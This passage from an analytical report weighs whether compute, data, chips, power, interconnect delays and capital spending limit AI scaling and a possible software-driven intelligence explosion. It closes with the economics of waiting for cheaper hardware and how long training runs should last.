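Forethought's more fundamental objection to the idea of a ceiling is that researchers need experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment takes. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and train twice as many models of a given ability. Doubling both K and L in the formula doubles Y, whatever the value of ρ. The ceiling therefore rises as software improves, and whether progress accelerates depends once more on r.

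A sceptic can reply that researchers need to experiment on models near the frontier, and that those models keep improving too. When training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory uses the gain to build a better flagship model, so an experiment on that scale still takes as many chips as before.

Forethought answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is a good argument against an elasticity close to zero, because then hiring more researchers couldn't have made up for the lost experiments. It is less persuasive against a milder bottleneck, because the number of researchers did grow. Much of the measured progress also came from methods that work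 better at larger scale, so the growth in training runs may have hidden a slowdown in new ideas.

If the chip supply were fixed, the largest training run would eventually stop growing too. The number of frontier experiments would then stay level, so a laboratory in a software explosion would be short of experiments, but the shortage wouldn't worsen each year.

Overall, Forethought puts ρ between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. It gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. The range for ρ depends largely on the judgement that a ceiling below ten times the current pace is implausible, and some of the five interviewees would presumably disagree with that. At a = 2/3, the low end of Forethought's own range, ρ = −0.2, gives a ceiling below ten.

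### Do small experiments predict large ones?

A fixed supply of chips matters much less if researchers can use small experiments to learn what will work in large models. Josephson calls this a crux of the debate in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for nine experiments the size of its flagship run. It could use a third of that to test 3,000 ideas at a thousandth of full size, a third to test the best 30 at a tenth of full size, and a third to test the best three at full size. This would give a huge AI workforce plenty to do, because somebody has to think of 3,000 worthwhile ideas, write the code and interpret the results. The interviewees in Forethought's study said that coding time, not compute, usually limits small experiments.

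The method fails if the best idea performs badly at a thousandth of full size, because the laboratory will discard it. One interviewee cited reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a researcher who tried it only on the older models might reasonably have given up on it. The interviewee also thought that generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by trying to fool a second network, needed a certain scale to work.

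Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise argues that methods that help more at larger scale create a compute bottleneck. The transformer is the most important known example.

However, the transformer also shows that small experiments can reveal a dependence on scale. Gundlach and colleagues saw its lead over the LSTM grow in models that a university can afford to train. Researchers who test an idea at several small sizes can see whether its advantage is growing, even if it is modest at the largest size. This works only for gains that change smoothly with size. If a method has no effect until the model reaches a certain ability, small tests won't show a trend to extrapolate. It is also harder to pick out the pattern among thousands of candidates than to see it in a design that everyone already knows is better.

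*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the evidence on compute as mixed. It notes that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs in some cases, as the scaling laws show, and might learn to do so better with more research. If AI researchers became much better than people at this, their labour could in effect substitute for frontier experiments.

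### What researchers say, and what a better test would need

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in five. Some of those who mentioned compute saw it as an engineering problem that more scaling could solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. The sample wasn't random, since the team invited 182 people and also recruited through its own contacts.

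Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. Such judgement reduces the compute that research needs, because a researcher who can recognise a bad idea without testing it doesn't have to run the experiment. A large workforce with poor judgement would therefore run short of chips sooner than a smaller one with good judgement. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems are already better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas will succeed.

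OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work in mid-August 2026, and that its researchers were running more experiments rather than fewer. This suggests that a shortage of labour had been holding back some experiments. But this is little evidence of what would happen with a fixed supply of chips, because AI companies have also been adding chips quickly.

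A direct test would vary labour and compute separately. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much progress each group makes. They also want to test how well methods from small training runs carry over to large ones, but doing this at the frontier requires a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes the extent to which compute limits frontier research as "not publicly established". Newer theory doesn't settle this either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models when AI labour can replace human labour but leaves the bottleneck in experiments to later work.

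Cunningham and colleagues propose the cheaper method of asking managers at AI laboratories how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The answers would help show which input is scarcer today. They would be much less useful for predicting an explosion, because doubling the number of researchers produces nearly the same result whether the eventual ceiling is low or infinite. Managers would need to say what they could do with a hundred or a thousand times as many researchers, which none of them has ever had.

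## How far data, chips, power and money can carry scaling

The supply of chips can still grow. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or a hundredfold in just under three years. Under the 2022 scaling law, each hundredfold increase brings only about half as much improvement as the one before. So even people who expect no intelligence explosion have reason to ask how many more such increases the world can supply.

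As of mid-2026, the largest known training run was for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times as large, would probably be feasible by 2030. The study estimated the largest run that each possible bottleneck would allow on its own.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
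|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power from sites across the United States | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the cluster | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power looked like the tightest limit, followed by chips. The study didn't predict whether anyone would pay for such a run.

### The stock of human text

The best-known forecast of a data shortage is *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024). It starts with the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so the indexed web holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. The paper's full calculation, which allows for uncertainty in each number, gives 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

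Much of that text isn't worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues judged from filtering experiments that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it without much loss. But a model can train on the same text several times. Earlier experiments had suggested that repetition could make a text collection worth between 3 and 15 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the top figure to 5 because later repetitions add so little. If 20% of the text is usable and repetition makes it worth four times as much, the 510 trillion tokens are equivalent to about 400 trillion, close to their central estimate.

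They then projected demand in two ways. The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year, a rate that would take them to 400 trillion in a little over four years. The second projection, based on how much compute developers would be able to afford, grew more slowly after 2030. Combining the two, they expected a single training run to use the whole stock in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. That run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If developers kept training small models on extra text to make the models cheaper to use, the date would come about a year sooner.

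Finding more text would delay the shortage only briefly. Demand grows 2.4-fold a year, so doubling the stock would add less than ten months. Private messages and closed social networks might bring the raw total to 3 quadrillion tokens, but that would add only about a year and a half, and training on them would seriously breach their writers' privacy. Hiring people to write is impractical for general training, since ten million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

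It is still early in the forecast range. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, it will reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in mid-2028, so the central date still looks reasonable. There is little sign of a text shortage yet, since OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than in earlier years. But the leading companies rarely disclose how much text they use, so outsiders can't tell how much is left.

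The forecast looks weakest on data selection, which Villalobos and colleagues didn't consider very promising because experiments had shown only modest gains. Patel and Han's later results suggest that better text can save a great deal of compute, at least for small models. Token counts also leave out much of what determines a model's performance. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

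Pictures and video could add to the supply of training data, but nobody knows by how much. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the world's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. Epoch AI's 2024 study counted each image or second of video as 22 tokens and got about 400 trillion for both. Neither estimate measures how much a model would learn about law or chemistry from video.

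### Data that models write themselves

In 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day, or more than 36 trillion a year. Developers can therefore have as much synthetic text as they are willing to pay for, but it is useful for training only if a model can learn something from it.

If developers train each model only on the previous model's writing, the models lose information. Suppose a fact appears in one passage out of a million, and a model writes a million passages for its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case the successor cannot learn it. Over several generations the text becomes more uniform and less like human writing. Researchers call this model collapse, and mixing in human text helps prevent it.

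Synthetic data works much better when a program can check it. A model that solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts has a 99% chance of finding at least one correct solution in 500 attempts. If a program discards the wrong solutions, developers can train the next model on correct ones that the current model rarely finds. The gain depends on how accurate the checker is. If it wrongly accepts just 1% of incorrect solutions, about half the solutions it accepts will be wrong, because the model produces 99 incorrect solutions for every correct one.

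Unlike mathematics and programming, most subjects lack reliable checkers. Epoch AI suggested in its study that models might be able to judge research papers or stories more easily than they can write them, which would extend the method to these subjects, but it called the evidence mixed and left synthetic data out of its estimates. It also gave a speculative estimate that generating the text for a new model would take about as much compute as training it, doubling the total. This would delay a company whose compute grows fivefold a year by about five months.

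### Does reinforcement learning scale?

Reinforcement learning avoids the text shortage in a similar way, because the model learns from its own attempts at problems. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that this can't continue for long. He compared two graphs OpenAI had published about o1, its first reasoning model. One showed how o1's score on a mathematics exam rose with more reinforcement learning, and the other showed how it rose when the model could reason for longer before answering.

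Using 100 times as much compute for thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times as much compute. Other researchers had estimated that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, about the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, improves a model as much as a thousandfold increase in thinking. Ord inferred that matching that gain through reinforcement learning would take a millionfold increase.

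A plausible reason for this is that pretraining corrects the model at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning the model may write many thousands of tokens before it receives feedback, and then only on whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

At first, reinforcement learning still took little compute for the improvement it brought, because companies had been doing so little of it. Each row in the table has ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one above. Ord estimates that each tenfold increase improves the model about as much as letting it think for three times as long.

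| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 9% |
| Equal | 2 | 82% |
| 10 times | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 times | 101 | 9.2-fold |

A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the middle row. Ord thought the other companies weren't far behind and expected perhaps one more cheap jump. Another millionfold increase from there would take as much electricity as the world produces in five years.

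The evidence for the slope is weak. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026), a reply to Ord, objects that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and that the graphs had few data points. Better training methods can also make the curve steeper. In one comparison at much smaller scale, one method's slope was more than twice another's. If the slope doubled at the frontier too, Ord's millionfold increase would shrink to a thousandfold. Nobody outside the laboratories has good data on this, so the factor of a million is little more than a guess.

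Ord's further suggestion that companies "may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence" has not held up well. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's best score on Epoch's capability index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 166 in September 2026. Pretraining had also started improving quickly again. Ord's point about thinking time has held up better, since OpenAI needed a huge amount of agent time to solve the Navier–Stokes problem.

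A company pays to train a model once, but it pays for the model's thinking time whenever someone uses it. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, so a task that costs $50,000 today might cost $500 in two years if the faster rate holds. Finding out what the best models can do still means paying the high initial price and using a lot of chips.

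### Why chip capacity has two growth rates

Epoch AI reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are hints of a further slowdown since then, but they aren't statistically significant. They may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin, which had no recorded sales by July.

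According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run AI agents on all chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold in a year. The chips' capacity for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of arithmetic capacity could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

The difference arises because the speed of running a model depends heavily on how fast the chip can read its memory. To write one token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory and do about two operations with each. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. If a model has 70 billion parameters at one byte each, reading them takes about 21 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes only about 0.07 milliseconds. If the chip served one user at a time, it would spend over 99% of its time waiting for data from memory.

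Companies get round this by serving many users at once, so that one reading of the parameters produces a token for each of them. But the chip must also store a record of every conversation, which becomes very large when an agent works on a long task. SemiAnalysis explains that long conversations fill the fast memory and force operators to move the records elsewhere, which takes time. A chip with larger, faster memory and better links to neighbouring chips can therefore run more agents even if it does no more arithmetic. The Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI introduced in November 2026 and used for the 4.6-fold figure, counts memory and communication as well as arithmetic.

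Memory is also one of the hardest parts to get. An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, joined in a step called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI, memory and packaging limited the output of AI chips in 2025, rather than the supply of processors. The Federal Reserve (2026) also describes high-bandwidth memory as an increasingly binding constraint. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70% of the world's main type of computer memory and most of the high-bandwidth kind.

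Chip manufacturers are expanding, but buyers want chips faster than manufacturers can make them. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026 and that customers were still asking for more. Broadcom, Google's partner, shipped twice as much computing power in Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes an estimate from May that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

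The leading laboratories can grow faster than the chip industry for a while by taking a larger share of its output. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their share was 25% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total grows 2.5-fold, they will be using all the world's AI compute in about three years. After that, they can't grow faster than the industry.

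### Power and the 2030 forecast

The chips also need large amounts of electricity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware. Colossus 2, which had led in September, was second with 946. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI sometimes infers these capacities from satellite images of cooling equipment, and it expects 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

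Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single site doubles every ten months and the record computing capacity every seven, or about 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold growth a year. The ratio of record computing capacity to record power capacity therefore grows by about 40% a year, which fits Epoch AI's earlier finding that leading AI chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year.

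The 2024 study estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model with 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts including cooling and other equipment. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, leaving the run needing roughly 200 times Llama's power, or about 6 gigawatts.

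The 2024 study expected campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and the first passed 1 gigawatt in 2026. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected Fairwater to be able to do more than 225 such runs every month by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as the study assumed, nine months at that pace would total about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Another fivefold increase over the following three years would be enough for the 2030 run.

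So construction is roughly on schedule, but the known training runs are behind. If training compute grew fourfold each year from Grok 4, the largest run would reach about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026. As of mid-2026, no publicly known run was close to that size. Companies may have trained larger models in secret. They have also had good reasons to use their chips for experiments and customers instead of one enormous run.

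Power may become harder to find. If the record for the largest site's power capacity kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 3.6 gigawatts by the spring of 2028. The largest site under construction is well short of that, but developers can build one in under two years, so a larger site could still be ready by then. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 announced projects of over 100 megawatts, and the developers of the largest intend to generate their own electricity off the grid. The 2024 study estimated that companies could add a lot of gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to.

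The trend has to end in the 2030s. A site that started at 1 gigawatt and doubled its power demand every ten months would need, by about 2034, as much electricity as the whole United States generates.

### Moving data between chips

A company with enough chips and power still has to make the chips work together. In each training step, the network processes a batch of text one layer at a time and then works back through the layers. More chips can share the work within a step, but they can't begin a step until the previous one has finished.

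Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that chips start to waste much of their time waiting for data when a three-month training run reaches about 10²⁸ FLOP.

To see why, picture one chip's share of the work as a cube. The chip's calculation is proportional to the cube's volume, and the data it has to move is proportional to the cube's surface area. If a company uses eight times as many chips, each cube's sides are half as long. Each chip then has an eighth of the calculation but a quarter of the data traffic, so it moves twice as much data for each operation. Beyond the threshold, extra chips still help, but each adds less than the one before. In a typical case, a thousand times as many chips would do only a hundred times as much work.

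Faster connections can push this threshold back. The harder limit comes from delays that remain however many chips or cables a company buys. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph take the minimum time for one multiplication, including communication between chips, to be 9 microseconds. A network with 100 blocks of layers needs 400 multiplications in sequence for each batch, which takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. The rest of the calculation is as follows:

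1. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, which leaves time for at most 2.2 billion batches.
2. At 4 million tokens a batch, the model can train on at most 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
3. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
4. By the 6 × N × D formula, the run takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

A larger run of this kind could not finish in three months, however many chips it used. Developers could use bigger batches, but beyond a certain size the extra text mostly produces the same correction to the model. They could also build wider networks with fewer layers, though nobody knows how much that would reduce performance. Better connections between chips might allow runs up to a hundred times as large.

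The ceiling depends heavily on the assumptions because it rises with the square of both the batch size and the length of the run. A nine-month run could reach about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP before waiting became a serious problem, compared with 10²⁸ in three months. The 2030 run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be somewhat above that threshold but far below the absolute limit, so it would be possible with 2024 technology, though wasteful. Nobody has tested this, since Grok 4 used only a twentieth of the compute at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect waiting to become a problem.

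### When spending meets the size of the economy

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, the 6 gigawatts for the 2030 run would cost $300 billion. The owner could use the site for other work before and after the run, but would have to find the money first.

So far, companies have found the money. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which account for most spending on AI infrastructure, reported $226 billion of capital spending for 2024 and have forecast about $755 billion for 2026. That is growth of about 1.83-fold a year. Growth that fast can't last very long, because the world economy produces only roughly $120 trillion a year. The table starts from $755 billion in 2026 and shows how many years spending would take to reach a given share of that output.

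| Growth in spending per year | 2% of world output | 10% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.9 years | 6.8 years | 12.5 years |
| 1.83-fold, the recent pace | 1.9 years | 4.6 years | 8.4 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 years | 2.5 years | 4.6 years |

The table leaves out economic growth, but even 5% a year would add less than a year to any figure in the middle row. Spending by individual laboratories is growing even faster. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. If that continued, Anthropic alone would spend 2% of world output in 2029 and all of it in 2032.

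Investors could stop funding the expansion well before then. Epoch AI calculated in June that the five big companies' capital spending was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow or use their savings to keep expanding.

Borrowing hasn't been a problem yet. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Of that, $34.5 billion is for Google chips, which a separate company buys with the borrowed money and leases to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected part, whose lenders are also last in line for repayment, pays 8.5%. Lenders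 clearly see a risk, but they don't yet think it is very high.

The share of world output that could eventually go into AI depends on how much revenue AI brings in. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. Wages make up around half of the world's income, so if AI could do a large share of paid work, investors might reasonably put far more than 2% of world output into it. If it mostly helps with software and office work, they would probably stop at a much smaller share.

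Once spending can grow only as fast as the economy, compute will grow mainly because chips get cheaper. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that, starting sometime between 2027 and 2029, training compute will grow three to four times more slowly than it does now. Repeating the scaling progress of the six years after ChatGPT would then take another 20 to 25 years. The dates are uncertain, and a big rise in revenue would push them back, but a slowdown by the mid-2030s will be hard to avoid unless AI has made the economy grow much faster.

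Spending can rise about 16-fold from its 2026 level before it reaches 10% of world output. On the scaling law's logarithmic scale, that is only a little more than half of one hundredfold step. Companies could get a few times more compute by putting a larger share of their chips into a single run. Beyond that, they need better methods or chips that do more calculation for the same money.

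## Whether to scale now or wait for cheaper hardware

New chips that do more calculation for the same money arrive every year or two, so a laboratory can get more computation from its budget by waiting. In December 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues at the University of Arizona worked out when waiting is worth the lost time. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* shows that a big enough calculation finishes sooner if you start it later on faster hardware.

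### The waiting rule

Suppose the computing power that a fixed sum buys doubles every 18 months, and that a job would take N months on a machine bought today. If you wait s months before buying, the machine will be 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the job will end in month

finish = s + N / 2^(s/18)

Each month of waiting delays the start by a month but shortens the computation by about 3.8%. For a 60-month job that is 2.3 months, so waiting gets it finished sooner. For a 20-month job it is only about three weeks, so starting now is faster.

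The same reasoning works for any rate of improvement. If price-performance grows at a continuous rate g, a short wait shortens a job of length L by g × L times the wait. Waiting therefore finishes the job sooner only if L is longer than 1/g. If price-performance doubles every 18 months, g is (ln 2)/18, or 0.0385 a month, and 1/g is 26 months.

A 60-month job started today ends in month 60. If hardware speed doubles every 18 months, it grows by a factor of e every 26 months, and the job finishes earliest after a wait of 26 × ln(60/26), or about 22 months. A new machine is then 2.3 times as fast, so the job takes 26 months and ends near month 48, a year earlier than if it had started today.

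| Length of job on today's machines | Best wait | Finished after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | none | 2 years |
| 5 years | 1.8 years | 4 years |
| 10 years | 3.3 years | 5.5 years |
| 100 years | 8.3 years | 10.5 years |

Any job worth delaying takes 26 months to run if it starts at the best time. Someone who starts later than that may still finish no later than someone who started at once. In an example from Gottbrath and colleagues, a person with a 40-month job could spend two years at the beach, buy a new computer and still finish within 40 months.

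The rule holds only if hardware keeps improving. *Simulations* (2012), which restates it for scientific computing, warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. AI chips already improve at a slower rate than the one originally used in the rule. Epoch AI estimates that their price-performance grows 1.35-fold a year, which makes 1/g about 3.3 years. Few computing jobs take that long, so better hardware alone is seldom a reason to delay one.

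The same problem arises in space travel, where a faster ship launched later may overtake an earlier one. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this an incentive trap, because a civilisation that always expects faster ships might never leave. In an example quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), travellers to a star six light years away should leave in about 635 years if growth continues at 1.4% a year, and their journey will then take 145 years. That journey time fits the 1/g rule if speed grows half as fast as the energy available, since a ship's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed. Travellers who calculate the best departure date have a reason to leave when it comes. In a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams, Kennedy also thought it would be wrong to wait longer in the hope of a breakthrough that beats the known growth rate.

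### How long a training run should last

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied the rule to AI. Gottbrath and colleagues fixed the size of the job and looked for the earliest finish. Sevilla and colleagues instead fixed the release date and the budget, and looked for the start date that fits in the most computation. An early start allows more training time, and a late one allows better chips. If the run lasts L years, the computation it can do by the release date is proportional to

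L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g, as before. A developer who would need to train for longer than that should start later.

With their 2022 estimate of hardware progress, the longest worthwhile training run was 3.6 years. A developer who starts early also commits to today's training methods, and accounting for improvements in those methods cut the limit to 1.2 years. Growing budgets, which give another reason to wait, reduced it further to 6.5 months. That last figure assumes that a developer can't add chips during a run. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a version in which a developer can spend new money on chips for a run already under way, and the limit rose to 10.2 months.

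Epoch AI has since updated the inputs. It now assumes that methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so effective compute per dollar grows about fourfold. Its limit on the length of a training run is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. For growth of exactly fourfold, the rule gives 12/(ln 4), or 8.7 months. The next table shows how much a developer loses by choosing another length.

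| Length of run | Effective compute by the release date, relative to the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.7 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 71% |
| 24 months | 47% |

A developer can miss the optimal run length by three months in either direction and lose only about 6% of the compute that the same money could have provided, but a two-year run loses more than half.

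Most training runs have been shorter than the limit. Large runs in recent years have often taken about three months, and the longest in a collection of 95 runs up to 2023 took six. Epoch AI finds that training times for the largest language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate they would reach the limit around May 2027, though the estimate ranges from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer training has supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once longer runs stop helping, developers will have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same pace.

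This agreement doesn't show that developers follow the rule. The average run in that collection used chips released two and a half years earlier, which would be odd if developers were timing their start dates to get better hardware. New chips also arrive in generations, so delaying a three-month run by a month usually brings no improvement. Developers probably keep runs short for simpler reasons, such as breakdowns and the fear that a rival will release first. The rule is more useful as an upper limit on run length than as a description of how developers plan.

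A small developer can rent a thousand chips for a week instead of ten chips for two years, so it has a strong reason to wait until shortly before its deadline. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't cover this case. The biggest developers can't wait and rent in this way, because nobody has a gigawatt of spare chips to rent out for a week.

Nearly four-fifths of the improvement in Epoch AI's calculation comes from better methods. Those methods will run on chips a laboratory already owns, so they are a reason to delay a large training run but not to delay buying chips. Whether to buy now depends on the slower improvement in hardware and on what the chips can do in the meantime.

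### What a chip earns and loses

In Gottbrath and colleagues' example, the researcher gets nothing until the job is finished, but an AI chip can earn money from its first day. If performance per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year, someone who waits a year pays about 26% less for the same performance, so buying now is justified only if the chip earns at least that much during the year.

Suppose a server costs $50,000 per chip, financing costs 8% a year, and electricity and upkeep come to $5,000 a year. Buying a year early then costs $22,000, made up of $13,000 in lost value, $4,000 in interest and $5,000 in running costs. In June 2026 Nvidia's B200 chip rented for $4.22 an hour, according to the Chinese financial news service 智通财经's *GPU租赁价短期承压、交付周期拉长至15个月，英伟达是否被市场严重误读了？* (2026). That is about $37,000 for a year of continuous rental, so the owner would break even by renting the chip out 60% of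 the time. If rents fell by 40%, the owner would have to rent it out almost all the time to break even.

Rents do move that much. The B200 had cost $6.11 an hour three weeks earlier. 财联社, another Chinese news service, reported in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) that by the end of November, multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30–40% within weeks. It attributed the fall to a new American export order that had left surplus chips in the country, more expensive financing, and delays in building data centres. Elon Musk confirmed that SpaceX had cut its prices for small clusters, but said that prices for clusters large enough to train big models were still rising.

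The smooth curve in the formula is therefore a poor guide to prices in any particular year. It describes how much performance new chips offer per dollar over the long run, while the price of using a chip next month depends on demand. A laboratory that waits a year during a shortage may pay more for the same computing.

Owners also have to guess how long a chip will stay useful. Google gives its servers useful lives of six years. If it spreads the cost evenly, its accounts value a three-year-old server at half its original price. If performance per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year, new hardware with the same performance would cost 41% of that price after three years and 17% after six. Compared with these replacement costs, the accounts somewhat overvalue the server at first and undervalue it by the end. Six years doesn't look absurd as long as someone still wants the computing.

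Limits on electricity could shorten that lifespan. If new chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, they do nearly four times as much per watt after four years, and the owner of a site with a fixed power supply may replace working chips to make room for them. Nvidia responds, as reported in Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA’s Older GPUs Still Earn Rent*, that customers still pay to use its older chips. They do, but chips have been in short supply for several years, and demand for older ones might not hold up in a surplus.

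### Rivals, experience and the option to wait

A laboratory that releases a model a year late may lose customers to its competitors, whereas a research group that finishes a star simulation a year late still has its simulation. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, "but that's not the world that we live in".

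Competition gives each company a good reason to spend early, but it can also lead all of them to spend too much. If two companies build early to win each other's customers, neither may gain any, and both will have paid full price for chips that soon lose value. *AI Capex Arms Race* (2026) argues that fear of losing out to competitors keeps companies spending even when the returns are uncertain.

Companies also learn by building. Engineers who have run a cluster of 100,000 chips know which parts fail and how to recover without losing days of training. Customers find faults that laboratory tests miss. A company that waits can hire people with some of this experience or read about it, but its knowledge will probably be late and incomplete.

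The rule also assumes that hardware improves by itself. In many industries, costs fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total output doubles, because manufacturers learn by producing and sales pay for the next design. The five researchers in Arizona could wait without slowing Moore's law because they bought a tiny share of the world's computers. If the few companies that buy most AI chips all waited, Nvidia and its suppliers would lose the money that pays for better ones. Each buyer would prefer that the others buy first, but if they all waited, hardware would improve much more slowly.

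Uncertainty about demand is the strongest reason to wait. Suppose a site costs $50 billion to build and is equally likely to be worth $80 billion, if demand is strong, or $30 billion, if demand is weak. Building now gains $5 billion on average. If the company instead waits a year to learn how strong demand is, it can build only if demand is strong. Even if missing the first year costs it $10 billion, it gains $20 billion half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $10 billion. Economists call this advantage the option value of waiting, and because of it a project can be worth postponing even when building now would be profitable on average.

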